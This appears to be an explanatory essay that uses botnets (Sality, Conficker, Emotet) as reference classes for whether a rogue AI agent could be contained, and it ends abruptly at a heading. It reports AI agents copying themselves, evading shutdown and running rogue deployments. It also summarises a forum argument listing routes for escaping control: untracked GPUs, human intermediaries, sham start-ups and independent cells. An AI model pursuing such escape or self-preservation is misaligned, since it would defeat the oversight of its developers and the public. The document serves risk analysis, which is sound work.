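# Botnets, Ransomware Groups and Fugitive Organizations as Reference Classes for Uncontainable AI

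## What "uncontainable" means and why past cases are used to measure it

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own, outside the control of its developer and any user. To run, it needs its model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and enough hardware to load them. Some people who write about AI risk call a future agent of this kind "uncontainable", meaning that nobody could shut it down once it was running on machines its developer did not control. States and companies have spent years trying to shut down networks of hijacked computers, extortion gangs and militant organizations. Quite a few survived, and in 2024 people brought them into the argument about AI in a short exchange on an online forum.

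### The 2024 claim and the reply to it

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, made the case for alarm on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Autonomous replication and adaptation, ARA for short, is the ability of an AI agent to copy itself onto new computers, pay for them, and change itself so as to avoid detection and shutdown. As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

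1. An agent that earns what its hardware costs can keep running without anyone's help, and an agent that earns more can pay for further copies. (Segerie's example is a GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models, rented at $1 an hour.)
2. Once a developer publishes the weights of such a model, or someone leaks them, copies circulate on file-sharing networks and nobody can delete them all.
3. A fully adaptive agent can hide, for instance by retraining itself slightly so that its weights no longer match the digital fingerprint defenders search for.
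4. Destroying every copy would take something like stopping the internet, which would in time starve the cities. Even then a copy could lie dormant on a private computer, and the agent "only needs to persist in one place to spread again".
5. Among surviving copies, selection favours those that preserve themselves and grow more capable, and in the long run they compete with people for energy and space.

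Conclusion: a fully adaptive agent loose in the world is past the point of no return, and humanity gradually loses control.

Segerie assigned that conclusion a 60% probability, given full adaptation. He reported the figure as a feeling and did not derive it. He also thought early versions would probably be "very dumb" and that society could perhaps stop them if they became disruptive enough.

Most of this argument concerns survival. Only the claim about selection connects survival to loss of control, and Segerie supports it with little more than an analogy to biology and a simulation of evolution in which playing dead helped organisms avoid elimination. He also expected the number of agents to level off, after which they can take over only if they become much more capable. They would have to do so on rented or stolen hardware, while AI companies trained rival systems on far more.

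Hjalmar Wijk replied in the same thread. He is a researcher at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* he went on to lead its 2026 study of rogue AI inside AI companies with Ajeya Cotra. His claim was narrower than Segerie's, and he argued for it in more practical detail:

1. An agent that has money still has to get GPUs, set them up and maintain them, and evade the people looking for it.
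2. Untracked GPUs sit all over the world, and many sellers and rental firms ask for very little identification. The agent could recruit people to buy them in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or have people found sham AI start-ups. If the United States and its allies clamped down, some other country might not.
3. Some data-centre operators ask few questions. Failing that, small installations in ordinary office buildings would need little power and would be hard to trace.
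4. The operation could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements.
5. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have proved very hard to eliminate fully, even for opponents who threw great resources at them.
6. None of this calls for superhuman ability, though parts of it are difficult.

Rogue AIs of roughly human level might be hard to shut down fully in a world like today's, even with a concerted global effort.

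Wijk did not expect rogue agents to get hold of 5% or more of all GPUs, and he thought their position would worsen as people handled newer chips with more care. He also did not think the skills needed for survival would be enough for an AI to take over or do significant damage. That would likely take significant further capabilities, many more resources, or an existing position in, say, the military.

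Segerie and Wijk agree that complete eradication might be impossible, but they disagree about what would follow. Wijk appeals to history in a single sentence, without naming any group or saying how long the efforts lasted or what anyone spent. He may well be right, but nobody can judge how much the history supports his view without details of the cases.

### Contained by whom, at what cost, and how completely

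Persistence means continuing to operate while capable opponents try to end the operation. An AI is uncontainable if it can persist against a stated level of effort. The term has no fixed meaning until someone specifies that level by naming an opponent O, a limit C on what O will spend, and an aim G that would count as success for O. An agent is then uncontainable if O cannot achieve G while spending C or less. The same agent can be uncontainable for one choice of O, C and G but not for another, so people who leave these unstated can disagree about whether it is uncontainable even when they agree on the facts.

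METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives an example of a complete statement about containment. It summarizes a study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally early in the year. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have launched a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents operating without human knowledge or permission, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority company effort to shut it down. Here the opponent is the company, the effort is whatever it would devote to an emergency, and the aim is shutdown. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The finding covers only companies acting against agents on their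 own systems. Copies on rented servers in a dozen countries would face other opponents, some of whom would need a court order to access the servers.

It may take a while to establish who should respond. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research institute RAND, participants played a US National Security Council committee facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to properly attribute the attack to shape the international response.

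Whether a rogue AI can be contained depends at least as much on the costs its opponents will accept as on who they are. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures against a rogue AI distributed across the globe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools deployed against the rogue. One of these might destroy an agent that ordinary police work never could. Segerie calls a fully adaptive agent "unkillable" partly because, he says, eradicating it completely would cost far too much.

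How much disruption people will accept to stop a threat also depends on how much damage it is doing. No government would shut down the internet to get rid of a nuisance. A network or gang that does modest harm tends to meet modest opposition, so its long survival is weak evidence about whether it would survive if it did severe harm. This complicates nearly every inference from past cases to AI.

Whether a rogue AI counts as uncontainable can depend on whether the aim is to eradicate it or to keep it small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rogue AI runs 100 cells and that a police campaign has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the cells' security arrangements are independent, the chance of finding all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The campaign would almost certainly fail to eradicate the AI, but it would leave only five cells on average. The result also depends heavily on independence.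 If one shared flaw exposes every cell and the police have a 95% chance of finding it, they have a 95% chance of ending the whole operation. Wijk distinguished between the two aims, writing that shutting down all rogue AI operations might be quite tough but that limiting their scale was "certainly possible". Segerie considered the last surviving copy and the chance that it would spread again.

Eradication may also be the wrong aim. Elias Schmied, writing on the forum LessWrong, imagined a swarm of AI agents that had copied its weights onto hacked data centres. He argued against trying to find and delete every copy, because doing so would be difficult and he saw a fair chance that the swarm would not be deeply hostile.

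### Botnets, ransomware and takedowns in plain words

Many of the past cases come from cybercrime. A botnet is a network of infected computers that an operator controls without their owners' knowledge. In the simplest design, the operator sends orders through a central command-and-control server, and seizing that server cuts the operator off. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another, so defenders have no central server to seize. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, ran for 23 years before a sinkhole operation ended it, according to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026). *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) defines sinkholing as redirecting infected computers away from the criminals and towards machines that defenders control.

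Ransomware is software used for extortion, typically by locking a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group supplies the software and other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks for a share of the proceeds. Ransomware groups often do best in a safe haven, a territory whose authorities will not or cannot act against them.

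A takedown is a coordinated action by police, courts or companies to end an operation by seizing servers, domains or money, or by arresting people. Reconstitution is the operation's return afterwards with the same people, code or brand. One of these can return without the others. If police arrest a botnet's operator and strangers run his software a year later, the code has survived but the organization has not. Most people would still call the arrest a partial success against a gang. The survival of a rogue AI's weights would matter more, because the weights are most of what the AI is.

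### Reasoning from a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to help forecast it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police have taken down 20 botnets and that 12 of them were operating again a year later. A forecaster judging the next takedown starts with a 60% chance that the botnet comes back, then adjusts that estimate for whatever is unusual about the new case.

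The starting figure depends on which cases are in the class. If five of the 20 were peer-to-peer botnets and four of those came back, the figure for a new peer-to-peer botnet is 80%, though it now rests on only five cases. How the cases were collected matters even more. If the forecaster found her 20 botnets in press reports, and reporters had ignored another 40 that never recovered from the first raid, the true rate of return is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Anyone who studies famous survivors runs this risk, because reporters are more likely to cover a botnet that comes back than one that disappears and leaves little trace.

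The same list can also be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, even if none of the 20 botnets caused one. Twenty cases are too few to justify a forecast of zero for the next botnet. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes beforehand that every possible underlying rate is equally likely, gives (0 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 4.5%. This estimate would fall slowly as more cases without a catastrophe were added.

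Wijk said only that rogue AIs *might* be hard to eliminate, and a handful of well-documented survivors is enough to make that credible. Estimating the probability that a particular AI would survive also requires evidence about groups that failed, and the assumption that AI agents resemble these groups in the relevant ways, which some people dispute.

### Two thresholds for catastrophic harm

Testing Wijk's other point, that survival alone need not bring significant damage, requires a threshold for catastrophic damage. California law sets a fairly low one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced AI models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The harm must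 come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September, adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

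The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so no past botnet or gang falls under it. Its figures are still useful for comparison, as long as they are applied to single incidents. A gang that stole $50 million a year for 25 years would take $1.25 billion in total but might never reach the threshold in any one incident. A model that escapes and then does little has not caused a catastrophe under this definition either.

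The higher threshold is the loss of human control over the world's future. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of "loss of control" and finds that they vary widely. In the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, the term covers AI operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers many ordinary software faults. Segerie's point of no return requires more than one escaped agent. It needs the strict sense, in which humanity can no longer decide its future and has no clear way to regain that ability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026)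 notes that partial losses of control happen in society all the time, and that people can recover from them if they have systems that can absorb the failure and rebuild.

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. This differs from the persistence of an operation, since a botnet can stay alive for years while doing little. Their middle grade, "bounded" loss of control, covers events that cause great damage and are "difficult but not impossible to contain". Their strictest grade covers events as severe and permanent as human extinction, and they left out gradual disempowerment as too uncertain. The strictest grade therefore fits Segerie's scenario badly, since he holds that "Loss of control arrives way before death." They also plotted 12 scenarios from the literature on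 a chart, but used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so the chart cannot show whether things that are hard to stop also tend to do great harm. Real cases offer at least some independent evidence on that.

### Why the meaning matters for warning

Segerie wrote at the end of his post that he was most uncertain about whether convincing warning shots will come before the point of no return. A warning shot is an incident alarming enough to make people act and mild enough to leave them time. A surviving AI could serve as one, depending on whether it grows.

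Suppose a rogue agent has 1,000 copies, and each month the number grows by 10% before defenders remove 15% of the total. After a year, about 450 copies remain. If defenders remove only 5% a month, there are about 1,700. A journalist could fairly report in both cases that the authorities had failed to get rid of the agent. But if the number is falling, people have a live demonstration of the problem and time to tighten controls on chip sales or pass a law. If it is rising, acting gets harder with each month of delay, and may eventually become impossible if the agents also become more capable.

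A weak point in the hopeful version is that a small, fairly harmless rogue AI may alarm nobody. People whose computers are in a botnet usually don't know it, and the public can get used to a crime that never quite goes away. Loose language adds to the problem. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions of loss of control will lead to "crying wolf" and make early warning shots harder to recognize. If officials call a shrinking population of agents "uncontainable" and nothing much happens, the public has some reason to ignore the warning when they use the word for a growing one.

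### Four questions for every case

A past case can inform a judgement about AI only if its record gives usable answers to four questions.

- **How long did it last?** The count should start when capable opponents first tried to end the operation. A network that ran for ten years before anyone moved against it has shown ten years of neglect.
- **What did its opponents do?** This covers money, people, years of work, legal powers and the number of countries involved, as well as whether they were trying to eradicate the operation or only to keep it small.
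- **What kept it alive?** Technical design, a safe haven, steady income and plain low priority are all candidates, and an AI agent might have some of these and lack others.
- **What harm did it do?** The two thresholds apply here: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, and, far above that, the loss of human control over the world's future.

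## Sality and Conficker: botnets that outlasted the efforts against them

Sality infected its first Windows computers in 2003, and its operator kept control of the resulting botnet until 31 August 2026. Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next), appeared in November 2008 and was still on nearly a million computers years after its operators had abandoned it. Police forces, security companies and volunteers worked against one or both of them. Sality survived as a network under its operator's control, whereas Conficker survived as software that remained on infected machines.

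### How Sality spread and stayed connected

Sality began as a virus that attaches its code to program files. When someone opens an infected program, the virus runs too and infects other programs. Its code changes from copy to copy, so antivirus software cannot recognize it by one fixed pattern. It spreads when people move infected files to a USB stick, a shared office drive or a file-sharing network. *Peer Pressure* (2026), an account of the takedown by CrowdStrike, the security company that ran the technical side, gives this way of spreading as one of two reasons for Sality's long life. Sality kept infecting machines without any work by its operator, whereas a criminal who infects machines through fraudulent emails has to keep sending them.

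The other reason was the way the machines kept in touch. From 2008, according to CrowdStrike's *Who is Salty Spider (Sality)?*, at least three peer-to-peer versions replaced the original botnet. Two of them were still running in 2026, and they worked roughly like this:

1. Some infected machines are directly reachable from the internet. These "super peers" form the backbone of the network. Most of the others sit behind a firewall or router that blocks contact from outside, so they have to make contact themselves.
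2. Every infected machine stores a list of super peers, which has a maximum length.
3. Every 40 minutes the machine checks whether the super peers on its list are still online. Those that answer gain reputation. Those that don't answer lose it, and the machine eventually drops them.
4. The operator releases an order into the network and the machines pass it on to one another. The order is either a file to install or a list of web addresses from which to download one.
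5. Each machine checks the digital signature on what it has received against a key built into the software. Only someone with the matching private key can produce a valid signature.

The police had no command server to seize. Taking a super peer offline would remove some stranger's infected PC, and the other machines would drop it from their lists after enough failed checks. If the police took down a website that held malware, the operator could send out a list of new addresses.

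The only thing Sality could do for its operator was install other malware. Over the years it installed programs that stole passwords, sent spam, relayed other people's traffic and flooded websites until they stopped responding.

### Its size, and the years of police work

At the botnet's peak, its operator had access to up to a million infected machines, according to Europol, the European Union's police agency. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports Europol's statement, which also linked more than 11 million IP addresses to Sality over its lifetime. An IP address identifies an internet connection, and many home connections get a new one from time to time, so a single computer can account for dozens. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, gives the figure as 11 million devices, which is very likely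 too many.

CrowdStrike reported over 15,000 infected machines at the time of the takedown, but this figure is less settled than most press coverage suggests. Smith, in *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup*, consulted CrowdStrike's account three days after its publication and found a figure of more than 33,000. He doesn't explain the difference. CrowdStrike may have seen more machines once those behind firewalls began contacting its servers.

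On either figure, the network had already lost over 96% of its peak size when the takedown began. Antivirus software and the replacement of old computers presumably account for much of the decline, though none of the announcements explains it. Sality's opponents failed to eradicate it for a very long time, but someone who cares mainly about scale could fairly call the period before 2026 a partial success for them.

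Sality was under serious attack for only part of its 23 years. Europol began supporting police work against it in 2017, helping forces in different countries find and take down pieces of its infrastructure as they came to light. Clubic, a French technology site, mentions earlier takedown attempts and cleanup campaigns but gives no details. Counting from 2017, Sality survived about nine years of opposition, which seems to have been fairly light until the end. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that the partners held weekly calls to coordinate in the final weeks.

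### The takedown, step by step

Sality's software checked who had signed an order, but it did not check who belonged to the network. It accepted any machine that was reachable from the internet and answered the standard greeting correctly. Defenders without the private key could not command the botnet, but they could join it and interfere with the lists that held it together. The operation went as follows:

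1. CrowdStrike's researchers took the software apart to learn how the machines communicated. One of them, Tillmann Werner, told Reuters that this was the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever conducted, according to Martin.
2. They turned to the super peers first, since these carried the network's traffic. During the routine checks they caused the machines to treat genuine entries in their lists as invalid and drop them.
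3. They put their own sinkholes into the emptied lists. The machines now reported to CrowdStrike, which could count them.
4. They could not contact the machines behind firewalls, so they waited. When one of these machines got in touch with a sinkhole during its own checks, they cleared its list as well.
5. Some machines might still have held an old order with working web addresses. Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania therefore acted against the domains that hosted Sality's malware, which closed what Help Net Security calls the last remaining path to new downloads.

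The machines then had no genuine peers to ask for orders. From the operator's side, CrowdStrike writes, they "simply disappear."

The takedown involved a fairly large group of participants for a botnet of this size. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* credits the FBI, the investigative arm of the Defense Department's inspector general, police units in three European countries, Europol, and Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines, took on working with internet providers to warn the machines' owners. Neither the department nor CrowdStrike gives a budget or a head count for the effort.

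CrowdStrike concludes that a peer-to-peer design is "not invincible". This is clearly true, but the operation exploited the missing membership check more than decentralization itself. A more careful designer could have had the machines accept only lists signed by the operator, but the network would then have depended on the operator's continued attention, which a peer-to-peer design is partly meant to avoid. Keeping defenders out altogether would be harder still, because a botnet recruits strangers' computers and a researcher can always infect a spare one on purpose and study it. If the software uses a secret to recognize fellow members, the researcher then has that secret too.

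### What Sality earned and what harm it did

For its last eight years, Sality mainly installed EggJagger, a program that watches the clipboard of an infected computer. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, EggJagger replaces it with one belonging to the operator, who receives the money unless the user notices the change.

CrowdStrike estimates that the operator took at least 12.1 million roubles this way, or about $150,000, which is under $19,000 a year. The operator seems never to have spent the coins, whose value peaked in January 2025 at around 147 million roubles, or $1.35 million. The estimate leaves out everything Sality installed besides EggJagger, and nobody has published a figure for the stolen passwords or the spam. CrowdStrike thinks the EggJagger money was enough to sustain one operator because the network needed so little upkeep.

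The operator also used the botnet for three known attacks that flooded websites with traffic:

- In April 2016 the target was an Arabic-language financial forum, for reasons that remain unclear.
- On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it was a forum on which people were discussing the offensive against Kharkiv as it happened.
- In September 2023 it was a Russian cryptocurrency exchange. The operator had compiled the attack program only seconds before uploading it, and CrowdStrike guesses at a personal grudge.

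All of this falls far below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The EggJagger takings were about 0.015% of that amount, or a little over 0.1% at their peak value. Including the cost of cleaning the machines would raise the total considerably. At $100 per machine (an invented price), cleaning a million machines would cost $100 million, spread over many years and owners.

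The three attacks do show that the operator could repurpose the botnet at very short notice. Someone with a million machines and worse intentions might have done much more harm. The record covers only what happened under one apparently unambitious owner, so it is weaker evidence of what the network could have done.

### Why it took so long, and whether the operator has come back

Sality's design explains why piecemeal seizures failed after 2017, but not the whole delay. Investigators had already used the same kind of list manipulation against two other peer-to-peer botnets, GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017. Werner's remark suggests that adapting the method to Sality was hard. Low priority probably mattered as well, because by the end the botnet was small and mainly stole modest sums from people who often wouldn't notice. A company had little reason to put its best researchers on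 Sality ahead of a gang that was shutting down hospitals.

The operator's location presumably helped too. CrowdStrike places the group in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia, based on the group's actions. The authorities announced no arrests and have not publicly named anyone. Martin writes that the operator remains at large and that it is unclear whether the disruption will prevent an attempt to rebuild.

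No report of a return seems to have appeared in the five weeks after the takedown, but that is too short a time to judge. CrowdStrike says the operation left the botnet irrecoverable, as Kapko reports. That may well be true of the old network, but its operator could still build a new one. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* describes how researchers took over a botnet called Waledac in September 2010, and the first generation of Kelihos appeared as its successor three months later. Defenders then took over Kelihos several times, and each time its operator rebuilt it to be more robust. The fifth generation lasted from the summer of 2013 until April 2017, when American authorities neutralized it and Spanish police arrested the man behind it. If Sality's operator follows that pattern, a successor could appear around the end of 2026 or later, though it would have to start with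 few machines or none.

### Conficker and its daily list of names

Conficker spread without anyone opening a file. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so it could infect computers whose owners had not installed the update. It also spread through USB sticks and office networks. It turned off Windows' automatic updates and several security services, according to the Conficker Working Group, as quoted by DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains. An infected computer therefore stopped receiving the updates that might have removed the worm.

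If a program always contacts the same domain, defenders can easily cut it off by seizing that domain, so Conficker computed a new list of domain names every day from the date. Its operators could run the same computation in advance, register one name from a coming day's list and leave instructions there for the infected machines to find that day. The machines accepted only instructions with a valid signature, as Sality's did.

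The weakness of this scheme is that researchers who reverse-engineer the worm can run the same computation and learn every future name in advance. Conficker's first versions produced 250 names a day. The Conficker Working Group, a largely volunteer coalition of security companies, researchers and organizations that administer domain names, began registering or blocking all of them and pointed many at sinkholes.

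The operators responded in early 2009 with a version that produced 50,000 names a day, spread over more than a hundred top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. Each machine tried 500 of these names. The Working Group now needed registries around the world to cooperate every day, with no end date.

Defenders could block nearly every name and still fail to contain the botnet. Suppose the operators control *k* of the day's 50,000 names. A machine that tries 500 names at random misses all *k* with a probability of about (1 − 500/50,000)ᵏ, or 0.99ᵏ. The operators therefore reach about 1% of the machines that day with one name, and about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) with 100 names. Defenders who blocked 99.8% of the list would have left 100 names open, and the operators could have used them to reach most of the network in a day. The operators would have paid for 100 registrations,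 while the defenders had to deal with more than 18 million names a year.

The new version also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. In April 2009, some of them received an update this way, which installed spam software and a fake antivirus product that prompted users to pay. So even if defenders had succeeded in blocking the domains, they would have closed only one of the two update routes.

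### What the Working Group thought it had achieved

The Working Group published a review of its own work in January 2011. It said its biggest success was keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet, and its biggest failure was being unable to remove the threat by cleaning up the infected computers. Variants of Conficker were still on more than five million machines at the time.

The claim of success seems broadly fair, although the April 2009 update makes the success less complete than claimed. The feared attack using millions of machines at once never came. It is harder to say how much credit the Working Group deserves, because the operators may have lost interest or been frightened off by the attention. Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to their arrest and conviction, and with the whole security industry watching Conficker, they had good reasons to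 build another botnet instead.

The admission of failure is more informative. With help from Microsoft and domain registries around the world, a coalition could cut off the operators' main channel within months, but it had no comparable way to repair the infected computers in five million homes and offices.

### Six years of cleanup

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied what happened next, using years of records from the sinkhole that infected machines kept contacting. Conficker suited the study because its attackers had gone, so changes in the number of infected machines mostly reflected cleanup and the worm's automatic spread.

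These records are noisy because one computer can appear under several IP addresses as its connection changes, and a whole office can share one address. The researchers used hourly counts, which reduce the first error. For each country they fitted a curve with a growth phase, a peak and a decline, which let them compare how badly the worm had hit countries and how fast they recovered.

The decline was slow. In the median country, Asghari and colleagues found a decay rate of 0.009 a week. If N₀ machines are infected at the start, the number left after *t* weeks is

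N(t) = N₀ · e^(−0.009t)

After 52 weeks, this leaves about 63% of the machines. The number halves roughly every 18 months and takalmost ten years to fall to 1% of its starting value. Extrapolating the curve further gives about 30 years to go from a million machines to one, though the curve shouldn't be trusted over that long a period.

*Post-mortem of a Zombie* reports that nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker six years after defenders had sinkholed the botnet. The number of infections fell even more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran Windows XP, the old system on which many of the infections sat. This suggests that some of the infections disappeared because people threw out the computers, not because anyone removed the malware.

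Several countries, including Australia, Germany and Ireland, ran national campaigns to help people clean infected home computers. Asghari and colleagues compared the decline in Conficker infections in such countries with the decline elsewhere and found no visible effect. General conditions, such as how developed a country's information technology was and how many people used unlicensed software, explained much more of the variation between countries. The Register (2015) called the campaigns largely failures. The study supports a slightly weaker claim, since it compares countries that differ in many ways and looks at a single worm. A campaign could have worked well against threats that were given higher priority.

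The researchers suggest that some internet providers may not have bothered their customers about Conficker because they judged a neutralized botnet too small a threat. That decision is reasonable for each provider, and it helps explain why the infections lasted. But the infections were still a sign of trouble. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reports that up to 10% of the computers with GameOver Zeus also had Conficker, which suggests that different criminals kept infecting the same poorly protected machines.

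Cleanup can go much faster. In March 2011 Microsoft led a takedown of Rustock, a botnet that sent spam. According to Microsoft figures reported in eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown*, the number of known infected machines fell from over 1.6 million at the end of March to just over 700,000 in June, a drop of about 56%. At Conficker's median rate the same drop would take about 21 months. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the easiest machines to clean probably go first and the Conficker rate is an average over years. Conficker also kept infecting new computers by itself. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that years of leftover infections are not inevitable.

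Recent data on Conficker are poor. DomainTools counted over 700,000 infected IP addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared. The newest figure seems to date from around 2020, when the antivirus company Bitdefender was still registering up to 150,000 detections a month, mostly in Brazil, India, Thailand and the Philippines, according to *After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*. Detections are not a count of infected machines, since one computer can produce many and a computer without Bitdefender's software produces none. A million machines declining at the median rate would have come down to about 96,000 in five years, which is at least compatible with Bitdefender's figure.

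The remaining infections can still be a nuisance because the worm guesses administrators' passwords, and too many wrong guesses can lock staff out of their accounts.

### Losing the operator and losing the machines

Defenders cut both botnets off from their operators but left the machines infected. A coalition of companies and police ended the operators' control of Sality in 2026, and volunteers largely ended it for Conficker in 2009. Nobody came close to removing every copy of either program, and after 2009 hardly anyone who could have paid to remove Conficker seems to have thought doing so was worth the expense.

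Without the operators' private keys, defenders could not order the infected machines to clean themselves. They could only stop others from sending orders and then ask millions of owners, through their internet providers, to clean the machines. Sality is especially laborious to remove because it infects ordinary programs. Smith advises owners of badly infected computers to rebuild the system and reinstall their programs from the original sources, since programs that appear to work may still contain the virus.

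An operator can even profit from machines that no longer receive commands. CrowdStrike warns that malware already installed through Sality remains active. That presumably includes EggJagger, in which case some victims are still sending payments to the operator's wallets.

The two kinds of containment also differ in how much upkeep they need. CrowdStrike describes the isolation of Sality's machines as permanent. Conficker's machines keep generating new domain names for as long as they run, so someone has to keep registering or blocking those names. If the defenders stopped, anyone who still had the private key could in principle regain control of the machines that were still infected.

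A botnet without an operator is mostly harmless because its software depends on someone else's commands, whereas a rogue AI agent would make its own decisions. A copy that had lost contact with all the others would still have its weights and could keep acting for as long as its hardware ran, so the method that neutralized Sality might achieve much less against it. But a large AI model would be harder to overlook than Conficker, which survives partly because it uses so little of a computer's resources that the owner never notices.

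### One flaw in every copy

Having thousands of copies in many countries protected Sality against accidents and local seizures, which affect machines separately, but not against a flaw that every machine shared. All the copies kept their peer lists and accepted unknown peers in the same way, so once CrowdStrike had a method that worked on one machine, it worked on the rest.

Having separate networks did not help the operator either. The two still running in 2026, versions 3 and 4, used incompatible protocols and different cryptographic keys, but they came from the same code and had the same weakness, and the operator lost both in one operation. The separate cells that Wijk imagined for rogue AIs would need different designs as well as different keys.

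The operator could not easily repair the flaw. Sality infects program files, so a corrected version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files on the same computers. CrowdStrike argues that this would have split the network rather than improved it, and the two incompatible versions running side by side look rather like such a split. Conficker's operators did change their design under pressure, from 250 domain names a day to 50,000, but only machines that received the new version benefited. Machines with older versions kept using the short list that the Working Group had already learned to block.

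An AI agent that could write and install its own software might avoid this trap, and the adaptation that Segerie worried about in 2024 was partly of this kind. The agent would have to notice the flaw before its opponents exploited it, but they may be slow to do so. Sality's machines had been communicating since about 2008 through a protocol whose weaknesses never changed, and the takedown that exploited those weaknesses came 18 years later.

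## Emotet, StealC and Mirai: networks and code that returned after police action

Sality's operator may yet build another botnet, as the people behind Emotet did. They lost their servers in January 2021 and returned ten months later with help from another criminal group. StealC, a password-stealing program that criminals rent, was running on a rebuilt network within five months of a police operation. The three people who wrote Mirai had published its source code before American investigators caught them, and others have been building botnets from it ever since.

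### Emotet's takeover from the inside

Emotet first appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins. It grew into a loader, which is malware that gets onto a computer and then installs other malware, and its operators sold this access to other criminals. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), an automated system sent out emails with Word documents that posed as invoices, shipping notices or information about COVID-19. Anyone who opened one and agreed to "enable macros" (small programs inside a document) infected the computer. The criminals who benefited from this access included the operators of TrickBot, another botnet, and of Ryuk, a ransomware program.

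Police and prosecutors from eight countries took over the network in January 2021, after what DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) gives as a two-year investigation. The operation went roughly like this:

1. Investigators gained control of Emotet's infrastructure, which consisted of several hundred servers around the world.
2. They redirected the infected computers to servers run by the police.
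3. Through these servers, German police sent the computers a replacement version of Emotet that no longer answered to the criminals. It was set to uninstall itself on 25 April 2021.
4. Dutch police found a database of stolen email addresses and passwords, and put up a website where people could check whether theirs were in it.

Machines infected with Emotet took updates from central servers, so whoever controlled the servers could tell the machines to remove the malware. This put the police in a stronger position than CrowdStrike would be in with Sality, whose infected machines it could isolate but not clean. But the replacement the police sent removed only Emotet and left any other malware that Emotet had already installed.

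The operation seems to have identified few people. Ukrainian police said they had identified two Ukrainians who took part in the scheme, and released a video of officers raiding a home, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). Eurojust announced no arrests. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reported that experts thought the takedown was unlikely to be permanent.

### How Emotet came back, and why it faded

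As the experts had predicted, Emotet returned. In mid-November 2021, researchers saw TrickBot installing a new version of it on computers that TrickBot had already infected. This reversed their earlier roles, since Emotet had supplied TrickBot with machines for years. The new Emotet had its own servers and encryption keys, so the police could not use their control of the old network against it.

The January operation had left the operators with nearly everything they needed to start again. Whoever ran Emotet was still free, and in 2024 police were still publicly asking for information about a man known online as Odd, whom they believed to be behind it. The operators presumably also had copies of the source code on computers that police had not seized. They could also use TrickBot, a botnet that had survived an attempt by Microsoft and the US military to disrupt it in the autumn of 2020. Through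 it, they could restart without the slow work of infecting the first machines one email at a time.

The second Emotet lasted about a year and a half, with long pauses, and its campaigns seem to have stopped in the spring of 2023. A change in Microsoft's software probably had more to do with this than the police did. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros by default in documents from the internet. Emotet's emails relied on these macros, and its operators had less success with other kinds of file. The police takedown, the largest operation of its day, had stopped Emotet for ten months. Its effect is hard to separate from that of Microsoft's change, because nobody knows how strong Emotet would have been in 2022 without the takedown.

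### StealC and the customers who run it

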